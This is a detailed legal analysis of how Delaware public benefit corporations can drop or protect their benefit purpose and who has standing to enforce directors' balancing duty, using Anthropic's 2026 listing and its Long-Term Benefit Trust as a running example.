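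The amendment included a protection for older companies. Under section 266(k), a charter clause that restricts mergers also restricts conversions if the company was incorporated before 1 August 2022, unless the charter expressly provides otherwise. Newer companies lack this protection, so one whose charter clause mentions only mergers may still be able to convert.

When a company's conversion to another state takes effect, it is no longer a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's PBC rules stop applying to it. It may or may not adopt benefit status under the new state's law. Earlier liabilities survive, and the conversion does not change which state's law governs events before the move. A stockholder could therefore still pursue a valid claim that directors neglected their duty to balance interests before the conversion.

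Stockholders of most private companies have appraisal rights in a conversion. Stockholders of a listed company generally have them if the company becomes an LLC, but not if they receive only shares in the converted corporation.

The leading decision on leaving Delaware is *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), in which the Delaware Supreme Court considered TripAdvisor's plan to move to Nevada. TripAdvisor's directors had heard in presentations that Nevada made it relatively difficult for stockholders to sue directors, officers and controlling stockholders. According to Morris James (2025), the board and a stockholder with more than half the votes approved the move, while minority stockholders voted overwhelmingly against it.

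The Court of Chancery applied the entire fairness standard because the controlling stockholder would gain protection from lawsuits that other stockholders would not share. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed and applied the business judgment rule. Paul Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Business Judgment Rule to Clear Day Approval* explains that protection from lawsuits that might never happen was too hypothetical to count as a special benefit. The National Law Review notes that the ruling does not cover a move made to avoid existing or threatened litigation, or one made with a specific transaction in mind.

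The Court of Chancery has since let a claim proceed where the alleged facts were much worse. The plaintiff alleged that a controlling stockholder and the chief financial officer had spent company money on themselves, then merged the company into an LLC whose governing agreement waived all fiduciary duties. Morris James reports that the court considered, among other things, whether the change reduced liability for past conduct or only for future conduct.

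TripAdvisor was not a PBC, so how *Maffei* applies to one has to be inferred. If a PBC moved on a "clear day", with no dispute expected, a court would probably not treat freedom from possible future suits over the balance as a special benefit to the controlling stockholder. A PBC would be in a weaker position if it moved after stockholders had threatened such a suit, or to complete a sale that its benefit purpose was hindering.

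### Moving the business out of the company

A company can leave its charter unchanged and transfer its business to another company. Section 271 requires a majority stockholder vote to sell all or substantially all of the assets, but the board can sell smaller parts by itself. After a sale to an ordinary company, the PBC still has its benefit purpose, and perhaps a large amount of cash, but the buyer runs the business without any duty to balance. Stockholders who dissent have no appraisal rights unless the charter grants them.

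A company can transfer all its assets to a wholly owned subsidiary without a stockholder vote, unless its charter requires one. The subsidiary can be an ordinary corporation whose directors have no balancing duty. The parent's directors still have that duty when they decide how to use their control of the subsidiary, so the transfer alone probably changes little. Section 271(c) also treats the subsidiary's assets as the parent's, so a later sale of the whole business to an outsider would need approval from the parent's stockholders.

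That safeguard covers only subsidiaries that the parent wholly owns and controls. If the subsidiary sold shares to outside investors, the safeguard would no longer cover it, and its directors would owe duties to new stockholders who had bought into a company with no benefit purpose. Section 271 does not specifically address this sequence.

A board can reach a similar structure by putting a new holding company on top of the existing one. Under section 251(g), this merger needs no stockholder vote and gives stockholders no appraisal rights. The holding company must have essentially the same charter as the old company, so it would be a PBC. Until 2020 the operating company also had to keep matching provisions, but National Law Review's *2020 Amendments to the General Corporation Law of the State of Delaware* (2020) reports that the legislature dropped that requirement. The operating company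 could therefore apparently come out of the merger without a benefit purpose, although no court has ruled on this. The holding company's stockholders would still vote on major steps by the operating company, such as selling its business.

The business can also end up with a lender, which would have no obligation to continue the benefit purpose. A board can normally pledge the company's assets as security for a loan without asking stockholders. If the company defaults, section 272 allows the lender to enforce its rights over those assets without a stockholder vote. The board may also hand the assets over voluntarily if they are worth no more than the debt this eliminates. If a charter clause requiring a vote on asset sales first took effect on or after 1 August 2023, it does not prevent these transfers unless it expressly covers them.

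### What a holder with 35% of the votes can block

Suppose a foundation holds 35% of a PBC's votes because it cares about the benefit purpose. The board wants to delete the purpose, and the charter doesn't require a special vote to do so.

Under the old two-thirds rule, the foundation could have blocked the deletion alone, because the other stockholders hold only 65% of the votes. Today's rule requires just over 50%, so the other stockholders can outvote the foundation if holders of about 77% of their stock agree.

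Whether the other stockholders can do this depends on who they are and how many vote. If five venture funds own the other 65%, they can sign a written consent in an afternoon. If thousands of small investors own it and the holders of only half those shares vote, the proposal can get at most 32.5% of the total and fails. The foundation's 35% is still a practical veto in a listed company with low turnout, but the foundation can't count on that, because a well-funded campaign or a few large funds could raise turnout.

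The foundation now needs half of the votes to be certain of blocking a deletion, instead of slightly more than a third. In a company worth $10 billion with one class of stock, a stake that size would cost $5 billion instead of about $3.3 billion. Under the old rule, the foundation could also have lost its veto when the company issued new shares. If the company issued voting shares equal to 10% of its existing stock and the foundation bought none, its holding would fall from 35% to about 31.8%, too little to block a two-thirds vote.

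The foundation has the same voting power against a merger, a conversion or a sale of the business. It has no vote on a transfer to a wholly owned subsidiary. A majority of the board seats would protect the foundation better than another 10% of the stock, because the directors could decline to propose any of these steps.

### Whether directors must balance before they drop the purpose

The balancing duty covers the board's management of a PBC's "business and affairs", with no exception for decisions about the company's status. The company is still a PBC when its directors vote to propose dropping its benefit purpose. The duty therefore seems to require them to weigh the public benefit and the interests of affected people before they recommend the change, although no court has ruled on a board that recommended one.

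The balancing duty would still let directors approve deleting a benefit purpose, even though deletion usually harms the benefit. A duty that forbade such harm would make exit nearly impossible, which the legislature can hardly have intended when it lowered the exit vote to an ordinary majority. Directors of a company that is running out of money, for example, might reasonably give up the purpose to secure an investor's rescue, because otherwise the employees would lose their jobs and the benefit would end anyway. On this reading, directors would err if they ignored the purpose when they made the decision. Stockholders have more freedom, because the balancing duty applies only to the board.

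A court would probably not examine the directors' reasoning closely. Under the safe harbor in section 365(b), a director making a balancing decision satisfies their fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders on two conditions. The director must be informed and disinterested, and the decision must not be so poor that nobody with ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

The Court of Chancery decided the closest case, *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, on 29 July 2026. According to Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression*, MPower Financing, a PBC that finances international students, ran short of cash in early 2025. Two of its largest lenders gained control through a financing deal that a special committee of independent directors had approved. Stockholders sued the committee, and they also sued the lenders for assisting it.

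The court dismissed the case under section 365(b) and held that a PBC's directors do not have the *Revlon* duty to get the best price when control changes hands. Wachtell Lipton (2026) summarizes the ruling as saying that directors "can and must" balance interests instead. The ruling supports applying the balancing duty to a decision that may lead to exit, but the stockholders in *Drakes Landing* were not trying to save a benefit purpose. Richards Layton's *Court of Chancery Holds "Revlon Duties" Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* notes that they did not challenge how the committee had considered the other interests. The court also left open whether it would sometimes apply a tougher test, which it called "PBC enhanced scrutiny", according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026).

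The protection in section 365(b) applies only if the directors are disinterested. Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict unless it would in an ordinary corporation. A director who had been promised a well-paid job by the buyer would have a more obvious conflict.

A controlling stockholder can also create a conflict. In 2025, Senate Bill 21 amended section 144 of the DGCL to protect certain deals with controlling stockholders from fiduciary claims. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors* advises companies to have an informed committee of disinterested directors, disinterested minority stockholders, or both approve such a deal. One of these approvals is enough for most deals, but a deal in which the controlling stockholder takes a listed company private needs both.

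Dropping a benefit purpose would not always be a deal of this kind. If the only effect is to give the company more freedom to seek profit, the controlling stockholder gains in proportion to its holding, like every other stockholder. The conflict is clearer if the controlling stockholder also wants to buy the company, or is a large customer whose contract is less favorable because of the benefit purpose. In those cases, section 144 might protect the decision if a proper committee approved it. These are inferences, although the court in *Drakes Landing* suggested that section 144 would have defeated the claims there even if MPower had been an ordinary corporation.

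Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, the court upheld the provisions of Senate Bill 21 that stockholders had challenged under Delaware's constitution. Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State's Business Law* (2026) quotes the judges as calling the changes "a legitimate exercise" of the legislature's authority. On 4 December 2026 the Court of Chancery applied the new law when it dismissed a challenge to the investment firm Silver Lake's purchase of the software company Zuora, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court tosses stockholder challenge to Silver Lake's Zuora deal* (2026).

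A court can still block a change that a committee has approved. In October 2026 the Court of Chancery stopped a stock restructuring at the internet company Cloudflare that was meant to preserve its founders' voting control. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that stockholders had shown a reasonable chance of proving that the special committee acted to appease the founders instead of serving the company. Law360 also reports that in November the court cleared the way for Cloudflare to seek immediate review. Stockholders could make a similar argument if a PBC's committee agreed to delete the benefit purpose mainly to please a powerful founder.

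## Charter provisions that make leaving harder

Founders and investors who want to protect a PBC's benefit purpose with more than the default majority vote have to arrange that protection themselves, using general corporate-law tools. Until 2020, Delaware's PBC statute set a higher vote for dropping the status. Delaware still has a similar rule for close corporations, which are small private companies that restrict who can hold their stock. Section 346 of the DGCL (as reproduced on LegalFix) requires two-thirds of each class to approve giving up close corporation status, and a charter can raise the vote to unanimity.

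### Supermajority clauses

The simplest tool is a charter clause, allowed by section 102(b)(4), that requires a larger vote than the statute does. According to the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, the larger vote can be of all the stock, of one class or of the directors. For example, a charter could require two-thirds of the outstanding votes to change the benefit purpose, or seven of nine directors to propose the change.

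When a charter requires a larger vote than the statute does, Section 242(b)(4) of the Delaware Code allows only that same larger vote to change or repeal the requirement. Without this rule, holders of 51% could delete a two-thirds requirement and then the benefit purpose it protects. The rule also covers larger votes of directors.

Section 242(b)(4) does not require a larger vote to adopt the clause. The board and holders of 51% can therefore impose a two-thirds requirement that holders of 65% cannot later remove.

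Section 102(b)(4) sets no upper limit on the percentage of votes a charter can require, but in a listed company with low turnout, a very high requirement could prevent any change to the company's purpose, including a good one.

A supermajority clause can also be too narrow. If it requires a two-thirds vote only to "amend" the purpose, a simple majority may still be able to remove the purpose through a merger, which has its own vote under section 251. A stockholder could argue that a merger that rewrites the charter is an amendment. Section 104 of the Delaware Code, *Certificate of incorporation; definition* (2019), gives this argument some support because its definition includes merger agreements that have the effect of amending a charter. A drafter can avoid the dispute by also applying the two-thirds requirement to mergers, conversions, asset sales and transfers to subsidiaries.

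Loosely worded charter provisions can lead to disputes when the statute changes. *Salama v. Simon*, a Delaware court opinion, concerned a charter under which a majority of the outstanding votes could increase the number of authorized shares. The company, relying on section 242(d), told stockholders that the increase would pass if votes for it outnumbered votes against. A stockholder argued that the charter set a stricter test, a majority of all outstanding votes.

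The legislature addressed this ambiguity in 2026. Under the new wording, the lighter test still applies when a charter merely recites the majority vote for changes in the number of shares. A charter displaces the test only if it expressly rejects it or requires a greater or additional vote. Richards, Layton & Finger (2026) similarly distinguishes charters that recite the default vote from those that expressly impose a supermajority.

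The lighter test does not apply to benefit purposes, but section 394 would let the legislature change that for existing companies. A charter would be better protected if it expressly required a two-thirds vote, even if the law would allow less, than if it repeated the default in force when it was written.

### What Veeva and Warby Parker require

The June 2024 charter of Veeva Systems, the listed software company, uses two thresholds. Both are percentages of all the outstanding votes.

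| Change to Veeva's charter | Vote required |
|---|---|
| Delete or reword the benefit purpose | Majority |
| Change the rules on directors' terms, removal and vacancies | 66⅔% |
| Change the limits on directors' liability | 66⅔% |
| Let stockholders act by written consent | 66⅔% |
| Change who can call a special meeting | 66⅔% |
| Change the sentence that sets these votes | 66⅔% |

Holders of just over a third of Veeva's votes can therefore block a change to the rules for calling meetings, but not the removal of the benefit purpose. Removing the purpose takes a majority of the outstanding votes, even if the law would permit a smaller vote, and changing that requirement takes a 66⅔% vote. So Veeva would probably still need the majority if Delaware extended the lighter test to purpose clauses.

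Veeva Systems' charter already required a 66⅔% vote to change its rules on the board before the company became a public benefit corporation, according to the *Proxy Statement* (2020) that asked stockholders to approve the conversion. The conversion proposal amended only the charter's heading and purpose article, and did not add the purpose to the provisions that require the higher vote.

The eyewear company Warby Parker had a similar arrangement at the end of 2021. According to its *Description Of Capital Stock*, amending "certain provisions" of its charter required two-thirds of the voting power. The examples include the removal of directors, voting rights, limits on liability and the ban on written consents, but not the benefit purpose. The filing's separate account of PBC status also mentions no special vote. A majority was therefore probably enough to change the purpose, although the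 list of examples is not exhaustive.

The supermajority clauses in both companies' charters look like ordinary takeover defenses, though two companies are a small sample. An investor who sees "two-thirds vote to amend the charter" in a summary of a PBC's governance should check whether that requirement covers changes to the public benefit purpose.

### A veto for a mission guardian

A charter can also let one stockholder veto any change to the company's purpose. The company creates a class of stock with a single share, often called a golden share, gives that class the veto, and issues the share to a person or organization that cares about the purpose. The share needs almost no economic value and no vote on other matters.

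Under the Fox and Snap ruling, the company could not remove this veto by amendment without the class's approval. A class also normally votes separately on an increase in its authorized shares, but section 242(b)(2) lets a charter leave that decision to the stockholders as a whole, as Veeva's and Warby Parker's charters do for their stock. If such a provision covered the guardian's class, the other stockholders could authorize more of its shares, and the board could issue them to people who would outvote the guardian. A merger could also eliminate the share unless its veto covers mergers.

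Even a well-drafted veto can't stop a change that the guardian approves. An individual guardian may die, sell the share or accept money to approve a deal, so the charter needs to restrict transfers and provide for a successor. A foundation can outlast its founders, and a state attorney general can oversee it if it is a charity, as OpenAI's nonprofit is. But a foundation that holds most of its wealth in company stock has a financial reason to approve a profitable exit.

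A purpose trust is another possible holder. It exists to pursue a goal and, unlike an ordinary trust, has no beneficiaries who can sue the trustees, so someone else must be able to enforce it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one example. According to Morley and colleagues, the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of its stockholders can enforce the trust, and a supermajority of stockholders can amend it without the trustees' consent. Members of the public cannot enforce it merely because they are its intended beneficiaries.

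A veto over the charter's wording does not make directors give the purpose much weight in their decisions. The power to elect directors is more useful for that.

### Founder shares and staggered boards

Founders can protect a purpose by holding shares with extra votes. Suppose they own 10 million shares with ten votes each, and the public owns 90 million with one vote each. The founders have 10% of the shares but 52.6% of the votes, so nobody can delete the purpose without them. They can also delete it without any other shareholder's support if the board agrees. If the charter required two-thirds of all votes to delete the purpose, the founders could still block a deletion, but they would need nearly 27 million public votes to approve one.

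Extra votes can expire. Warby Parker's ten-vote shares will become one-vote shares by 1 October 2031. A founder's shares convert sooner if the founder leaves the board or stops working for the company, or 12 months after the founder's death or disability. In the example above, conversion would cut the founders' share of the votes from 52.6% to 10%. Until then, Warby Parker can raise money by issuing nonvoting shares, which would delay the dilution of its founders' control.

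Veeva Systems no longer has this form of control. In 2020 BlackRock held 5.8% of Veeva's one-vote shares but only 2.3% of the total votes, which implies that the ten-vote shares carried roughly 60%. Their holders, acting together, could have blocked the removal of a benefit purpose. Veeva later filed a certificate retiring the ten-vote class, and its 2024 charter gives every common share one vote.

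A staggered board can also help protect the purpose. Directors serve three-year terms and stockholders elect about a third of them each year, so an investor who wants to drop the purpose normally has to win two annual elections to replace most of the board. Warby Parker's stockholders can remove directors early only for cause and with a two-thirds vote.

Companies should put a supermajority requirement for removing directors in the charter, not the bylaws. Richards, Layton & Finger (2020) describes a case in which a stockholder argued that such a bylaw conflicted with section 141(k), which lets a majority remove directors. The Court of Chancery found the argument persuasive.

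Winning the two elections needed to control a staggered board may take little more than a year, and staggered terms don't protect PBC status if the sitting directors want to drop it. Directors and stockholders can also agree to end the staggered terms. Veeva asked its stockholders to do so at the same 2020 meeting that considered the benefit purpose. Ending the staggered terms required 66⅔% of the outstanding votes, with abstentions counting against the proposal, while adopting the purpose required a majority. By 2024 Veeva's directors served one-year terms.

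Section 203 of the DGCL hinders one kind of exit, a merger with a hostile buyer. According to Warby Parker's filing, an investor who acquires 15% of a public company's voting stock generally cannot merge with it for three years. The restriction does not apply if the board approved the merger or the share purchase beforehand, if that purchase took the investor to at least 85% of the voting stock, or if the board and holders of two-thirds of the other stock approve the merger. Because the board can lift the restriction in advance, section 203 does not prevent a friendly merger that removes the company's public benefit purpose.

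### Agreements with stockholders

A company can also contract with a stockholder who wants to protect its public benefit purpose. Section 122(18), in the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter, lets the company promise not to take specified actions, or to take them only with the consent of named people or bodies. *DE SB313* added this power in the Delaware General Assembly's 2023–2024 session.

A foundation about to invest could, for example, have the company promise not to change its benefit purpose without the foundation's approval. The board can make that promise without a stockholder vote. The board also sets the minimum the company must receive in return, and the foundation's agreement to buy stock may be enough.

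The person who gives consent does not have to be a stockholder, so a consent requirement is one of the few ways to give people who own no stock a formal say over exit. The company must make the contract with a current or prospective stockholder, but it could promise that stockholder to seek approval from, for example, a panel of outside scientists. Section 102(d) might allow something similar in the charter itself, because most charter terms can depend on a decision by "any person or body" if the charter clearly explains how the decision affects them. It is uncertain whether a court would let an outside panel veto a charter amendment this way.

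A contract is usually easier to undo than a charter clause. The company and the foundation can agree to cancel it without asking other stockholders who relied on it. Any contract term that contradicts the charter is unenforceable against the company, so the lawyers must check the contract against the charter.

Enforcement could also be difficult. Section 122(18) leaves remedies to the law that governs the contract. If a court awarded only damages, the foundation might struggle to prove that the loss of a public benefit had cost it money. It would do better to seek an order stopping the change, but it would need to learn of the plan in time. Section 122(18) does not specify what happens to a charter amendment that a company has already filed in breach of the contract.

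### Entrenchment and outdated purposes

A charter probably cannot make a benefit purpose permanent by forbidding changes to it. Section 242(a) lets a company amend its charter "in any and as many respects as may be desired", and Veeva's charter expressly reserves that right. The company can only decide whose agreement a change requires. The protection this gives depends on who those people are, what they want and how easily they can be replaced. A two-thirds vote requirement gives little protection if three funds hold 70% of the votes and want to sell.

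People with a veto may use it for their own benefit. A founder can invoke the mission to keep personal control, and an investor with a blocking stake can demand a better price for agreeing to a deal. Warby Parker acknowledges in its filing that its defenses may prevent changes in the board and management and obstruct deals that stockholders consider good for themselves. In 2020, Veeva's board recognized that staggered terms could promote stability and a long-term outlook, but recommended annual elections to make directors more accountable.

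Making a charter's purpose hard to amend can also preserve a purpose that no longer makes sense. Practical Law (2020) advises drafters to describe the benefit rather than the current method of providing it. A PBC that exists to provide nutritious meals can then change how it provides them without amending its charter. But a broader purpose gives directors more room to interpret it, so restricting changes to the wording protects less.

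A company can avoid much of the entrenchment problem by restricting only changes to the benefit purpose and steps that would remove it. Stockholders could still replace the directors every year by an ordinary vote and change the rest of the charter by majority vote. Veeva's charter does nearly the opposite, requiring a supermajority to change the board's rules but only a majority to change the purpose.

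Mergers make it harder to write a charter provision that protects only the benefit purpose. If the charter requires a two-thirds vote only for charter amendments, a majority may be able to remove the purpose through a merger. Extending the requirement to every merger would let holders of just over a third of the votes block a sale that keeps the purpose intact. The charter could instead require two-thirds only when a merger would leave the business without the same benefit purpose. The buyer might still delete the purpose after taking full ownership, so the clause would also need to require that an independent guardian hold a continuing veto over that change.

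The company could also set an expiry date for the lock, as Warby Parker did for its founders' extra votes, or require stockholders to renew it every ten years. Later stockholders could then drop an outdated purpose more easily, but opponents of a still useful purpose could wait for the lock to expire.

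## Who can sue when the balance is neglected

Neither a supermajority clause nor a guardian's veto helps if the directors keep the wording of a benefit purpose but stop paying attention to it. Someone would then have to sue them, and sections 365(b) and 367 of the DGCL allow few people to do so.

Section 365(b) rules out claims by the intended beneficiaries. Under the statute, PBC status gives a director no duty to a person because that person has an interest in the named public benefit or an interest that the company's conduct materially affects. Users of an AI product or neighbors of a data center therefore have no claim against the directors for failing to consider their interests, even though the directors must consider them. The exclusion covers only duties that would come from PBC status, so a company must still meet any duty it owes someone under a contract or a safety law.

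Under Section 367, plaintiffs can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company's shares are listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less.

Shareholders of an ordinary Delaware corporation can sue without any such minimum holding. Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he sued over Elon Musk's pay package. A shareholder with so few shares in a listed PBC could still bring that kind of case, because section 367 covers only suits to enforce the balance. The section's wording would also let the holder of a single share sue a PBC for failing to send out its biennial statement or for amending its charter without the necessary vote. Defendants will no doubt argue that some of these suits are really balancing claims, to which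 the minimum applies.

Section 367's ownership threshold applies whichever interest the board is accused of neglecting. It therefore also protects a board that takes its benefit purpose seriously from suits by stockholders below the threshold who think it has given up too much profit.

### From a permission to a prohibition

Until 2020, section 367 permitted stockholders above the threshold, which was the same as it is now, to sue to enforce the balancing duty, providing that they "may maintain a derivative lawsuit". In a derivative suit, a stockholder sues on the corporation's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the corporation. In an individual, or direct, suit, the stockholder sues over a personal loss and keeps the recovery. The old wording didn't address individual suits, so a holder of ten shares could argue that the threshold did not apply to a claim that the board's neglect had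 injured stockholders directly, for instance in a merger.

House Bill 341, the act that lowered the exit vote, closed that gap. Under the amended section, plaintiffs below the threshold may not bring "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" to enforce the balance. The section also clarifies that plaintiffs who meet the threshold must still satisfy the other conditions for a derivative suit.

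Read literally, the broader wording would have the odd effect of preventing a PBC from suing its former directors for neglecting the balance, even if its new board wanted to, because a corporation doesn't own its own outstanding shares in any useful sense. A court might well decide that the legislature meant to restrict only suits by stockholders. The same literal reading would stop a state attorney general from suing to enforce the balance, but a court would have less reason to depart from it in that case, since nothing in sections 361 to 368 gives an attorney general that role.

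### The threshold at Anthropic

Anthropic's share sale shows how much the listing rule matters. According to Bercea, in *Anthropic IPO*, the final prospectus put the number of outstanding shares at 13.22 billion after the public offering and a simultaneous private sale to seven companies, excluding 147 million shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the underwriters had exercised the option in full. That brings the total to about 13.37 billion shares, two percent of which is about 267 million.

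| Share price | Shares worth $2 million | Value of 2% of outstanding shares |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offer price) | 24,097 | about $22.2 billion |
| $88.91 (close on 20 November) | 22,495 | about $23.8 billion |
| $111.50 (first trade) | 17,938 | about $29.8 billion |

At the offer price, the 2% test would require about 11,000 times as much stock as the $2 million test. The $2 million test is lower for any listed PBC worth more than $100 million, so in practice it is the only one that matters on an exchange.

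Section 367 refers to outstanding shares, which don't include unexercised options, so $30 billion is too high a figure for 2% of Anthropic at the offer price. That figure is based on a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which includes options, restricted stock units and other rights to receive shares later. Singh explains in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that valuations with and without these rights measure different things.

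Before the listing, only the 2% test applied to Anthropic's investors. The company's last private funding round, in May 2026, valued it at $965 billion, so a 2% stake would have been worth about $19 billion. An investor with $1 billion of stock could not have sued alone in October but could have by the end of November. The 2% test would again be the only one if a buyer took the company private and left some minority stockholders in place.

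For ordinary households, $2 million is still a lot of stock. They can pool their holdings, but reaching the threshold at the offer price would take 241 people with 100 shares each. A $2 million stake is a small position for a pension fund or a university endowment. Listing also puts standing, the legal right to bring the claim, within reach of a well-funded advocacy group, which could buy the shares, keep them as an investment and be able to challenge later decisions.

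### Whether the founders, the trust or the largest investors qualify

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each co-founder held between 232 million and 244 million shares at the end of September, including about 2.8 million in options and restricted stock units. Even the largest holding is roughly 1.8% of the shares outstanding after the offering, so no co-founder could meet the 2% test alone, but none needs to because the $2 million test now applies.

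Before the offering, by contrast, at least four of Anthropic's seven co-founders could probably have sued alone. Subtracting the new shares from the public and private sales leaves at most about 11.95 billion shares, and 2% of that is 239 million. The true threshold was lower because part of Amazon's stake came from notes that turned into shares only when the company went public, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Four co-founders each had more than 239 million shares, even without their options and stock units. However, all seven work for the company and two sit on its board, so they are unlikely plaintiffs.

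The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, almost certainly can't sue over the balance by itself. It holds one share out of more than 13 billion. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that share has no economic rights, and the Associated Press reports that the trust cannot sell it. It is hard to see how such a share could have a market value of $2 million. Section 367 counts plaintiffs' holdings together, so the trust could join a suit with stockholders who meet the threshold, but its share would add nothing to the total. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote but also has no economic rights, so it wouldn't help meet the threshold either.

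The trust that Anthropic created to keep its directors faithful to the balance can replace some of them but can't sue to enforce the balance. This limit may matter little, because replacing a director is quicker than litigation and doesn't require the trustees to persuade a judge that the director broke the law. The trust can still go to court over its own rights, such as in a dispute about who won an election for a board seat, because that is not a suit to enforce the balance.

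Two outside investors hold well over the 2% threshold. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google's at 13.4%, before slight dilution from the underwriters' extra shares. Nearly all of this is nonvoting Class N stock, but section 367 counts nonvoting shares too. Either company could have sued alone even if Anthropic had never listed.

Amazon and Google have little reason to sue. By Bercea's figures, Anthropic has committed to buy at least $110 billion of computing capacity from Amazon and about $121 billion from Google. If either company sued on the claim that the board was developing AI too fast for the public's good, and won, it would put its own sales at risk.

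### Bringing a suit

Suppose a pension fund holds $5 million of stock in a listed AI developer and suspects that the directors approved a product launch without considering evidence that the product endangered users. The fund has enough stock to sue under section 367, but it still has to meet the rules that apply to derivative suits at any Delaware corporation.

Section 327 requires a derivative plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the transaction it complains about, unless it later received the stock by operation of law, such as by inheritance. A fund that first bought shares after the board approved a launch can't bring a derivative suit over that approval. People who first bought Anthropic stock on its first day of trading can't bring derivative claims over earlier decisions.

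Section 327 requires the fund to have owned some stock when the board acted, but Section 367 requires it to own $2 million of stock only when it files. As worded, these sections would let a holder of one share at the time of the launch buy the rest afterwards. If the share price dropped between the purchase and the filing, the holding could fall below $2 million, so a careful plaintiff would buy more than the minimum.

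The fund needs evidence before it files, because a Delaware court will expect specific facts. Section 220 of the DGCL lets any stockholder with a proper purpose inspect certain company records, however few shares it owns. Senate Bill 21 narrowed these rights in 2025. A stockholder must now describe its purpose and the records it wants with reasonable particularity, and can mostly inspect only a set list of formal documents, including board minutes and the materials directors received in connection with their decisions.

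Those documents are useful for a balancing claim. If the board's papers on the launch contain forty pages on revenue and nothing on users, the fund has a case worth bringing. The fund will struggle if the real discussion took place in emails or chat messages, because to get records outside the list it must usually show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are essential. If the company has no minutes at all, a court can order a substitute.

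A stockholder far below the section 367 threshold might not get even the minutes. In *AmerisourceBergen v. Lebanon County* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court held that stockholders investigating wrongdoing do not generally have to show that they could win a lawsuit. But it did not rule out refusing inspection in the rare case where a stockholder wants the records only for a lawsuit that a purely procedural obstacle, such as lack of standing, would defeat at once. A small stockholder would have a better chance of getting the records with another use for them, such as campaigning against a director's re-election.

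A claim that the directors harmed the corporation belongs to the corporation, and the board normally decides whether to pursue it. The fund must therefore either demand that the board sue or explain why a demand would be pointless. If the board refuses the demand, a court will usually uphold the refusal under the business judgment rule.

To skip the demand, the fund has to disqualify at least half of the board, which means four directors on a board of seven such as Anthropic's. Under *United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg* (2021), another case about the company that is now Meta, a director doesn't count as impartial if he or she:

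- received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct;
- faces a substantial likelihood of liability on the claim;
- lacks independence from someone in either position.

This is probably the hardest step for a plaintiff who cares about the public benefit. Section 102(b)(7) lets a charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance counts as neither for this purpose if the directors had no conflict of interest, unless the charter says otherwise. So at a company with the usual charter protection, directors who neglected the public face little risk of having to pay damages, and the fund can't disqualify them on that ground. It would need to show that they stood to gain personally or answered to someone who did.

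A derivative plaintiff must normally remain a stockholder throughout the case. In *Lewis v. Anderson* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a stockholder who loses their shares in a merger also loses the right to continue a derivative suit. The claim passes to the buyer, who will seldom want to sue the directors who sold it the company. The court made exceptions for a fraudulent merger meant to end the suit, and for a reorganization that leaves the stockholder's ownership essentially unchanged.

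A merger can therefore remove a benefit purpose and end a pending suit about its neglect on the same day. Moving to another state is less drastic because the stockholders keep their shares in the converted company. If a company deletes the purpose by charter amendment, the fund also keeps its shares, but an order requiring the directors to balance interests in future would no longer make sense.

A stockholder whose claim is individual rather than derivative avoids the demand rule and section 327. Delaware courts classify a claim by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery. A claim over neglect of the public does not fit either category well, because the people harmed may own no stock and the corporation may have profited from the neglect.

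That mismatch also weakens the incentive to sue. If the fund wins, the most useful result is probably an order that the board reconsider the launch, which might lower the value of the fund's own shares. Lawyers who take stockholder cases for a share of the recovery would earn little. In *Drakes Landing*, the 2026 decision about the student lender MPower, stockholders sued over a financing deal, and suits about money will probably remain more common.

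### What people without stock can use

Employees are the outsiders most likely to qualify to sue, because many are also stockholders. An Anthropic employee with 24,097 Class A shares could have met the threshold at the offer price. Unvested stock units don't count toward it, and the special Class E shares that Anthropic authorized for employees have no economic rights. Even among employees who qualify, few would want to sue their employer's board.

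A state can also qualify if its pension fund owns enough stock. Otherwise, users, members of the public and governments have to rely on laws that apply to all companies, not just PBCs.

Securities law punishes false statements to investors. Under the main federal antifraud rule, only people who bought or sold the stock can sue for damages, although the Securities and Exchange Commission can act without owning any. A statement of purpose as broad as Anthropic's is hard to prove false. A company that told investors it had completed a safety test when it hadn't would face a much greater risk of liability. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that going public may matter most for the information companies disclose, partly because securities law requires them to and partly because they want investors' trust. People who own no stock can read those disclosures too.

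Consumer-protection law covers deceptive claims to customers. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can enforce it, and many state laws also let customers sue if they lost money. The plaintiff needs a reasonably concrete promise, so "We test every model for this risk before release" is easier to litigate than a promise to benefit humanity.

People whom a company has wrongfully injured can seek compensation under tort law. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI faced several wrongful-death suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to self-harm and violence. These plaintiffs don't need to own shares, and their claims would be much the same if OpenAI were an ordinary corporation. But they have to prove that the product caused a particular injury, and they usually sue after it has happened. The balancing duty applies earlier, when the board is deciding what risks to take, and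 it covers harms spread so thinly that no single victim would sue.

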